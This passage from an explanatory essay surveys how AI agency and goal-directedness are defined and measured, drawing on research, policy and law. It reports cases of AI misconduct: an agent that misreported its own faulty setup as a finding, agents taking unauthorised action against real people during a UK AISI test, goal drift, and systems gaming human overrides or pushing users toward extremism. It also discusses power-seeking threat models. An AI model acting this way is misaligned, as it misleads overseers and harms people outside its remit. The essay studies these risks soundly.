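A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. A driver with an inaccurate map may take a wrong turn while trying hard to reach their destination. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases by examining a model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

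The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published. It saw a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The researchers checked whether each move was one that an optimal policy would allow. On the smallest grids 97% of the agent's moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open grids, but only 67% of its moves were optimal in the mazes.

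Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. These changes test whether the agent can cope with unfamiliar settings, though a rotated grid is still fairly familiar. In a harder variation, a locked door blocked the way, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time, which shows some ability to find the means to an end.

The key also caused mistakes. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

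They give two reasons why behaviour alone can't show what an agent is aiming at. An agent may fail repeatedly because it lacks the ability to succeed, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well while that suits it. They therefore trained small programs called probes to work out what each square of the grid contained from the numbers inside the model. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, its estimates of the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares out, but it often missed walls.

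The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on this map. This suggests that many of the agent's errors came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Some of those matches could be coincidence, because there are only four moves and often two of them are equally good. The agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this gap to having to choose one position each for the agent and the goal from a blurry map. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

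It's also unclear whether the model uses the map that the probes found. The researchers could change its choice of moves only by altering its internal states at every layer at once. Okasha suggests that a goal is an inner state that both represents an outcome and helps to cause the behaviour. The probes are evidence of representation, but they don't establish that what they found helps to cause the model's moves.

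### Keeping to a goal over a long task

A grid takes a few dozen moves at most, but agents increasingly work on tasks so long that they can lose track of the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, called this goal drift and measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave a model one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, while other messages favoured a competing goal, such as profit. An agent that put 80% of its available budget into low-emission companies in an undisturbed run but only 60% in the test would have a drift score of 0.2.

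In one test, the agent received emails from unhappy investors and news of successful rivals, but no instruction to change its goal. All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling an agent that the stated goal was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal greatly reduced the drift.

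A stronger prompt helped less when the agent had to switch from an intermediate goal to its main one. In this test, the agent first had to make money until the fund reached a certain size, as a step towards its main goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice that this had happened, buy low-emission shares and sell the others. The longer the money-making phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest version it kept slightly too many of its old shares. The agents were generally worse at selling the wrong shares than at not buying more of them.

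Arike and colleagues concluded that drift occurs mainly when a task requires flexible behaviour. An agent under pressure from emails can keep pursuing its goal by repeating what it did in earlier rounds, but the same repetition makes it drift when the task changes. The digger wasp's routine similarly works until somebody moves the cricket. Success in the email test is therefore good evidence of persistence but poor evidence of flexibility. The switching test is better evidence of flexibility because the agent has to adopt new means for the same top-level goal.

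To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. Agents given more random text drifted more, while filling the same space with one repeated word fragment had much less effect. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

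Newer models do better on the original email test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. With its transcript in their context, several continued in the wrong direction. Some others identified the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively, for example by investing new money correctly but leaving the old shares in place. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

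A company could create the same situation by replacing the model in an agent partway through a job. The new model may be unreliable when it starts from its predecessor's context, even if it is reliable when it starts from an empty one, so testing it only from an empty context wouldn't be enough.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents accept new goals. After the agents had sought profit for 15 rounds, the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, whereas the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that kept seeking profit may just have been following the pattern in their context rather than being loyal to their original goal, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

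### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A library agent that always wanders off to study the buildings has a different problem from one that wanders somewhere new each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate such failures by running a model many times on the same problem and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10 and a model answers it three times:

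| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 4 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| 7, 10, 13 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, usually at least 30 times on each problem. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer and took more actions.

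Harder problems take longer, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same problem. The long attempts succeeded about as often, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most of them, so lengthy reasoning may be partly a sign that an attempt is already going badly. Averaging several attempts also reduced variance, but an agent can't do this once it has acted, for example by sending an email or selling a share.

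The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose, and the results were noisy. The paper nevertheless predicts that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The LessWrong user RobertM disputed this in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). Error-incoherence is only a share of a model's error, so a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, and a model that almost never makes a mistake can still score close to 1 if its few mistakes are scattered. RobertM didn't see why a score close to 1 should reassure anyone about what such an accurate model might do.

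In replies to RobertM's post, the paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. They still defended their main argument, that if variance dominates a model's errors, any unintended goal it pursues is likely to differ from one run to the next, which is safer than pursuing the same goal every time.

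That point is reasonable for separate runs, but it applies less to what happens within a run. If a model steadily and competently pursued a different wrong goal in each of ten runs, its errors would count as highly incoherent. According to the replies, the paper didn't study whether errors within a single transcript are consistent. Its results also don't conflict with the evidence of goal drift, because an agent that drifted towards profit in every run would have a large bias and little variance.

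Of the four senses of "flexibly", recovery is the closest to what the measure captures, though the match isn't exact. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it. An agent that noticed and corrected its own mistakes would therefore be less likely to get a different result each time.

### Current agents at work

The models in these experiments are all weaker than the best agents of late 2026. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Because the projects come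 from many fields, the index mainly tests whether agents can handle varied and unfamiliar work. It doesn't separate what an agent can do from how fully it uses that ability.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) looked more closely at how agents fail. They gave agents tasks from the work of their research organisation, Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards for its employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that required judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

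A month later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. The agents in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) also had difficulty inventing new methods. They were asked to improve on a way of training AI without having seen a technique that human researchers had recently published. Even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains.

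Settling for a first attempt resembles measuring each block once. Both mean stopping when more work would probably have helped, and in research, stopping early also suggests a weakness at finding new means. The block experiment separately tested whether the models could measure well, but Epoch's results don't include an equivalent test. A model might stop at its first draft because it doesn't apply itself or because it can't tell what is wrong with the draft. A tester could find out which by giving the model the same draft with improving it as the only task. The original shortfall would be one of goal-directedness if the model then made the draft much better, and one of ability if it couldn't.

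## Definitions by checklist and by degree in policy and safety work

Experiments like these take a lot of work, and each covers only a few models. People who write rules for AI systems, or track the ones on sale, usually need a definition they can apply by reading a product's documentation. Many use a list of properties and treat each one as a matter of degree.

Several such lists draw on the one that Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) gave in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They named four properties that tend to give an algorithmic system more agency, especially in combination:

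1. Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without its operators or designers specifying how.
2. Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human intervening.
3. Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
4. Long-term planning: how far its makers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict the distant future.

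A person compiling a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and its user might not know which papers were relevant.

Chan and colleagues deliberately didn't say how much of each property makes something an agent. Different fields use "agent" in so many ways that discussions of the word easily end in confusion. They also didn't need a dividing line, because they wanted to anticipate harms from systems with more agency than those already in use, which only requires comparing the agency of two systems.

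They do seem to draw a line when they write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. This is hard to square with a scale that has no cut-off, especially as the robots seem to score well on directness of impact. Low underspecification might be a better reason, since engineers usually program such robots' movements in advance.

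Like Timaite and Castelle, Chan and colleagues considered the worry that calling software an agent distracts from the people responsible for it. They replied that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so one party can be the agent while another is responsible. They chose the word partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do.

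### Turning the list into a line

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used Chan and colleagues' properties to decide which systems to include in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of systems available in 2024. To qualify, a system needed meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold a conversation and summarise web searches. It also had to handle diverse open-ended tasks, which excluded programs that only propose fixes to code.

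The index included 67 systems. It excluded AutoGPT, Herd's main example, because the compilers classified it as a framework for developing agents. They also used some discretion with systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released.

A comparison with ChatGPT-4o is easy to understand, but it goes out of date as ordinary chatbots acquire tools. For the next edition, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, replaced it with four requirements, all of which a system must meet:

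- Autonomy: it can do most of a task independently, though it may still need a person for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: given a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, it can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
- Environmental interaction: it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer.
- Generality: it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

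Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and admitted 30, though they excluded some for reasons unrelated to agency, such as not being publicly available. The library agent would pass the goal-complexity test if it could reliably search twice and save a file. The threshold of three tool calls is only a convention, since nothing important changes between the second call and the third. But two people who apply the test to the same product will probably agree, and they are less likely to agree on whether the product "flexibly pursues goals".

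### Two graded scales

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines "agenticness" as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". It divides agenticness into four components. Goal complexity is how hard the goals would be for a person and how wide a range of them the system can achieve. Environmental complexity is greater for a program that plays any board game expertly than for one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, and independent execution is how reliably it works with little human help.

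Shavit and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4. They also wanted to keep agenticness separate from how well a system performs and how general its abilities are. This is difficult because, among their components of agenticness, goal complexity increases with the range of goals a system can achieve, and independent execution includes reliability.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, made generality a dimension of its own. They grade systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions and call the result an agentic profile. Two of their profiles compare a plain chatbot with a model that can use tools:

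| Dimension | ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Reason for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 3 | The chatbot needs a person to start each task and check the output, while Claude can take a long series of actions without direct supervision |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 | The chatbot affects the world only through what people do with its answers, while Claude can also operate a computer |
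| Goal complexity | 3 | 4 | Both handle complicated requests, but Claude is better at coordinating several objectives |
| Generality | 3 | 3 | Both work in several different domains |

The efficacy grade combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. A system with minor impact scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it acts only through people, and 3 in the physical world. Each step up in impact adds one, so Claude, which has intermediate impact through people, scores 3.

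The travel-booking system does not fit well into any of these three environments. When it buys a ticket, it is not in a simulation, no person carries out the purchase, and it handles no physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude mainly in the environment where people act as intermediaries, but they acknowledge that it can affect the world more directly through other software.

The profiles also compare two different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. Without its tools, Claude would have lower efficacy and probably less autonomy, but it might still handle complicated goals better than ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel emphasise that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and surroundings.

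### What "flexibly pursues goals" leaves out

OpenAI's phrase "adaptably achieve complex goals" is very close to Herd's "flexibly pursue goals". One difference is that a system can pursue a goal without achieving it. Auto-GPT pursued many goals in 2023 but achieved few, so it fit Herd's definition better than OpenAI's.

Herd's definition covers much of these lists. "Goals" corresponds to goal-directedness. "Flexibly" covers adaptability and much of underspecification, since a system that hasn't been told how to proceed has to find its own means. On some readings, "flexibly" also covers generality. "Pursue" suggests some planning, but with no minimum length.

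The definition leaves out access to the world and freedom from supervision. Suppose the company runs two copies of its travel system. One buys tickets itself, and the other fills in the same orders but waits for an employee to approve them. They have the same model and goal, and both would change tools after reading that the tools were crossed. They pursue goals equally flexibly, and the causal definition also treats them alike. But if both choose the wrong flight, the first buys the ticket, while an employee can still reject the second's order.

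There is a reasonable case for keeping these matters out of a definition of agency. Someone can reduce supervision by changing a single permission setting, and it would be odd to say that this made the system more of an agent. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks, uses "agency" for pursuing an objective by manipulating an environment and "autonomy" for acting without full human supervision. Anyone assessing risk will still need to know about both.

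### Official definitions

In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, asked the public for advice on keeping agents secure. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* defines an AI agent system by its parts, as "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for taking discretionary actions. The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excludes chatbots that are not set up to act autonomously.

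This definition describes an agentised language model almost exactly but excludes AlphaGo, which contains no generative model. It is nearly the reverse of Herd's, because it mentions tools and effects on the world but not goals. That suits a security document, since an attacker who hijacks an agent can misuse its tools whatever goal its user gave it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post about that report, describes an AI agent as a system that can sense and change its surroundings fairly independently, use tools to reach its goals, and adjust when conditions change. It reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and work for long periods with little supervision. Chan and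 colleagues use "agentic" as the adjective for agency, so a powerful system working alone could be highly agentic in their sense without being "agentic AI" in the OECD's. The post notes that its views are not necessarily the OECD's official ones.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't define an AI agent. The European Commission says that agents are "not a separate category of AI" and that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover them. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned in November 2025 that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA, reports that the Commission has since updated its guidance to confirm that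 the Act covers agents. Under this approach, nobody has to decide what counts as an agent, but legislators would need a definition to write a rule for agents alone.

### Agents in law

In US law, as Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal must also agree. A person can meet this definition by following exact instructions, without being very flexible, but a mouse that flexibly pursues cheese can't meet it.

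Both meanings involve incomplete instructions. Suppose a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight for up to $100 but doesn't name a delivery company. The law lets the agent choose any company that fits a reasonable understanding of the task, much as Chan and colleagues' underspecified systems have to find their own means. A human agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. Software can't be liable in this way, so someone else has to pay.

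A legal agent also owes the principal loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent whose user wants an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the agent may have searched very flexibly. Herd's definition doesn't specify whose goals an agent pursues, so it doesn't cover this disloyalty.

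Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with, who may need to know whom it represents. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected both loyalty and this kind of disclosure because they usually consider only the agent and its programmer or user.

### A word stretched too far

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, complains that researchers now use "agent" for almost anything. Two papers at the same AI conference had the word in their titles, but one was about language models that make medical decisions together and the other was about programs that learn games such as hide and seek by reinforcement learning. Bent worries that researchers can't compare results when each benchmark assumes a different meaning, and that policymakers will copy the confusion into rules. The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge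 and Nicholas Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term".

Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning over several steps, and keep an updated record of the state of its environment. Bent then grades qualifying systems as threshold, intermediate or advanced for environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and autonomy. Simple chatbots fail these minimum requirements. A robot vacuum cleaner passes because it stores a map, plans its route and returns to its charger, even though it can't learn to clean better.

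Bent expects some researchers to object that a stricter definition would stifle new ideas, and others to object that nobody could enforce one. Bent replies that the present vagueness already does more harm, and that researchers can adopt the scheme voluntarily wherever it is useful.

A bigger problem is that the proposal doesn't settle the most common disputes. Bent calls language models with tools a "significant edge case" that may qualify as agents if their effect on the environment is "genuine" and their goal-directed behaviour goes beyond "simple pattern matching". People who disagree about whether Auto-GPT is an agent are likely to disagree about whether those words apply to it, whereas counting tool calls gives an answer, though it is a cruder test.

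### Capping agency

Some researchers want to limit how much agency developers may give AI systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems by how much control over a program people have handed to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, which tool to use, and whether to keep going. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

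Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people increase as people give up control, so developers should stop short of the top level. They doubt that AI systems have agency in the philosophical sense, since nobody has shown that such systems have beliefs or desires, but their argument doesn't depend on this kind of agency. An engineer can often identify a system's level from its code. The limit is less clear because it applies to systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding assistants such as Claude Code already do much of their work by writing and running code, and whether the limit covers them depends on what counts as a constraint.

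*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and limiting agency inside the model itself. It divides agency into three properties. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance. Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing its strategy when it meets obstacles, which is close to what Herd meant by flexible pursuit. A system that readily accepts new goals would seem to have less agency on this account, because its preferences are less rigid, whereas a wide range of goals places a system higher on OpenAI's scale.

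Boddy and Joseph propose a slider for each property, which would work roughly like this:

1. Run the model on scenarios that involve the property, and train a probe, as Arghal and colleagues did, to estimate its level from the model's internal numbers.
2. Train another probe to find a direction v in those numbers along which the property increases.
3. While the agent is working, replace the internal state h with h + αv. A negative α reduces the property.
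4. Adjust α until the estimate reaches a chosen target between −1 and 1.

Earlier researchers had used this method to read and change a chatbot's internal picture of its user, including the user's age and education. With a slider for agency, regulators could require tests before release, ban all systems above a maximum setting, and set a lower maximum for sensitive work. Insurers could charge more for higher settings. Boddy and Joseph expect internal measurements to be harder for a deceptive system to manipulate than its visible behaviour. They haven't yet tested the proposal on agents, and step 3 may not be easy, since Arghal and colleagues had difficulty changing a model's moves.

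### What a cap would need from a definition

A single limit on agency requires a rule for combining several properties into one number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo driverless car a 4 each for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and a 2 for generality. The car's grades add up to 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 13, but if generality counts triple, Claude scores 19 and the car 18. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add up their grades, and their definitions don't specify which weights are right. Setting a separate limit for each property avoids this problem, but regulators would then have to justify several limits.

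The numbers also have to be comparable across models. Boddy and Joseph would scale α so that a value of 1 moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that reading usually varies. If reducing independent operation by this amount made one model ask for confirmation twice as often but hardly changed another, the same legal limit would be strict for one developer and have almost no effect on the other.

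A cap would also have to specify which system it applies to. If a model with low goal persistence gave up after a failed booking, a scaffold could restart it with the same goal until it booked a ticket. The model and scaffold together would be very persistent, even though a probe inside the model would show that the developer had complied with the cap. A scaffold could also answer the model's requests for guidance automatically, without any person seeing them.

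None of Boddy and Joseph's three properties measures what a system can access. An agent that gives up easily and often asks for help could still do serious damage with one command if it controlled part of a power grid, while a very persistent agent in a sealed simulation could do much less. A regulator concerned about such damage would have to limit the system's tools and permissions as well, and could do so without measuring its agency.

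## Whether a working definition is enough for safety analysis

Tools and permissions determine what an AI system can do. Predicting what the system will try to do with that access is harder, and most arguments about this start from some idea of agency. Researchers disagree about how precisely agency must be defined. Some arguments seem to need only a working definition such as Herd's, while others seem to need a formal one. Researchers could also drop the word "agent" and reason about narrower properties.

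### The case for a working definition

The argument that a working definition is enough has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An argument about risk needs only the properties that its steps use.
2. The main argument about dangerous AI agents uses planning towards objectives with a model of the world.
3. "Things that flexibly pursue goals" picks out roughly the systems that plan in this way.
4. So the loose definition is enough for that argument.

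Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a detailed version of the argument about dangerous agents. It has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
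4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, perhaps more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 5% and raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

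A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict the effects of actions such as gaining more computing power or stopping people who try to turn it off. AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board.

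Carlsmith's standard example of agentic planning is a person arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco. An AI system qualifies if it works similarly enough for the comparison to predict its behaviour. It doesn't have to keep learning after training or maximise expected utility, which the theorem in *Discovering Agents* requires. A system that only answers questions could qualify. So could a system whose parts don't plan individually, which means a language model and its scaffold might qualify together. Writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough for a bare model to qualify, because the model may not have chosen the text to further any objective.

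On a weak reading of "flexibly", the loose definition includes thermostats, which Carlsmith excludes along with forest fires and balls rolling downhill. He emphasised planning partly because people will say that a microwave is "trying" to warm their food, but not that it's planning to. Including too much does little harm when someone is listing systems to examine. It matters more within the argument, because a system can seek money as a means to something else only if it can represent what money would do. A thermostat can't, so the argument doesn't apply to it, even if it can bring a room back to the set temperature after someone opens a window.

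An argument needs only the properties its steps use, but those properties have to stay the same from one step to the next. Suppose someone calls a booking assistant an agent because it retries failed searches, and then concludes that it will resist being switched off because agents plan strategically. Both statements are reasonable only if "agent" means something different in each. Carlsmith considered muddy abstractions of this kind one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. He reduced the danger by naming three properties and using them throughout, which requires no mathematics.

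A more serious gap is that planning doesn't by itself lead to seeking power. Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that systems which plan strategically for the wrong objectives will, by default, also seek power in ways nobody intended. They would do so because power helps with almost any objective. But he presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim, which could turn out to be false. For example, a system that runs an electricity grid might plan cleverly to send all the electricity to one town and never consider plans to gain more control. Training might encourage this, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice.

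Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from an experiment where OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The programs earned reward only for hiding or finding the hiders, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith thought it unclear how much these programs were planning. Their behaviour was still informative, and a more exact definition of an agent wouldn't have settled whether more capable systems will do the same.

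People can also recognise harmful goal pursuit without a formal definition. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes this partly to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned task. In a later summary, AISI (2026) explained alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. These ordinary words were enough to identify the problem, stop the tests and start an investigation.

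They were less useful for working out what the agent had been aiming at. In its first report, AISI couldn't say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, or how likely similar behaviour was elsewhere. Describing harm that has already happened is also easier than showing that a system won't cause harm.

### The case for a formal definition

One clear example can show that a system pursues something. To show that it doesn't, an analyst has to consider every way in which it might. The main argument for a formal definition concerns conclusions of this negative kind:

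1. Some safety analyses conclude that a system does not aim at something.
2. Whether the conclusion is right depends on what the analyst treats as a decision, and on what that decision responds to.
3. A loose definition doesn't tell the analyst how to identify either.
4. So these analyses need a formal definition.

Two examples from *Discovering Agents*, a content recommender and an actor-critic system, show how such conclusions can go wrong.

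### A recommender that optimises predicted clicks

A recommender rewarded for clicks might push its users towards extreme opinions, because people with such opinions click more predictably. In 2021 Everitt and other researchers proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. Their diagram has five variables: the user's original opinion, a model of that opinion, the recommendation, the user's opinion after seeing it, and the number of clicks the model predicts.

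In the diagram, the user's new opinion has no effect on predicted clicks, so the recommender seems to have nothing to gain by changing anyone's opinion. The researchers judged the design safe for this reason.

*Discovering Agents* points out that this depends on where the predictions come from. Websites commonly train such a model on past users' behaviour. Suppose the model predicts how often a user with moderate opinions will click in the week after seeing one of two videos. The figures below are invented.

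| Video | Clicks if the outrage video makes users more extreme | Clicks if users' opinions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 10 |
| Outrage | 14 | 6 |

If the outrage video changes opinions, users who see it click 14 times on average. The model learns this figure from past users, so the recommender chooses the outrage video. If the video didn't change opinions, users would click only 6 times, the model would learn that figure instead, and the recommender would choose the calm video. The recommender therefore adapts to how its recommendations change people, even though it never observes their new opinions.

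In the two-layer diagrams of *Discovering Agents*, an arrow runs from the mechanism for the user's new opinion to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's decision rule. The original diagram has no mechanisms, so it can't show this route. By the causal test, the recommender's influence on opinions is goal-directed.

The researchers probably had a different prediction in mind, one that doesn't depend on how recommendations change users. A model making that prediction would give 6 clicks for the outrage video whether or not the video changed opinions, and their conclusion would be right. But the same diagram fits both designs, so nobody can tell from the diagram alone whether the recommender is safe. *Discovering Agents* concludes that researchers can trust this kind of analysis only if no other mechanism affects the mechanisms of variables that aren't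 decisions.

### A learner with two parts

In the actor-critic system, the actor chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. The critic's utility measures the accuracy of that rating:

critic's utility = −(reward − rating)²

Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of 2 for taking the left road and 6 for taking the right. If the critic rates the left road 2 and the right road 8, the actor goes right and the critic's utility is −(6 − 8)² = −4. The critic learns to lower its rating of the right road to 6, which raises its utility to 0, and the robot keeps going right.

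Together, the actor and the critic find the road with the highest reward, though neither aims at a high reward on its own. The critic gains as much from correctly rating a bad road as a good one, and the actor follows the ratings even when they are wrong. If the reward on the left rose to 9 and the robot sometimes tried that road, the critic would raise its rating and the actor would switch.

A diagram that shows the critic as the only agent hides this. In that diagram, the robot's surroundings and its reward don't lie on the path from the critic's ratings to the critic's utility, so the standard analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. The safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the problem privately in 2019 as a reason to doubt such analyses.

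The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* find two agents here, which avoids the mistake but doesn't complete the analysis. The standard method for identifying incentives works for only one agent, and the paper leaves a multi-agent version to later work. For now, an analyst has to use the simpler single-agent diagram. An agentised language model could have a similar structure, with one prompt proposing actions and another scoring them. Someone who checked each prompt separately might find nothing wrong with either.

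*Discovering Agents* also applies its method to a system whose decisions a person can override. Such a system generally does better if its decision rule accounts for how the person overrides it. For example, if a manager always cuts spending requests by 10%, a system that knows this can get the full amount it needs by asking for about 11% more. The description "it pursues its goal, and a person can overrule it" is accurate but omits this kind of adaptation.

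These cases support the claim that a loose definition is too weak for negative conclusions. "The recommender flexibly pursues predicted clicks" is true of both versions of the design, so it doesn't distinguish them. It's less clear that the remedy has to be a formal definition, since an engineer who knew that the predictions came from past users could have explained the danger in plain English. But the formal procedure tests every pair of variables, including pairs that nobody thought to ask about.

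The original mistakes also came from formal analysis. Both diagrams had exact rules for reading off incentives, and the problem was what the analyst had put into the diagrams. The causal definition reduces this risk, but if the model leaves out users' opinions, the algorithm can't detect that the recommender adapts to changes in those opinions.

### Rough concepts under strong optimisation

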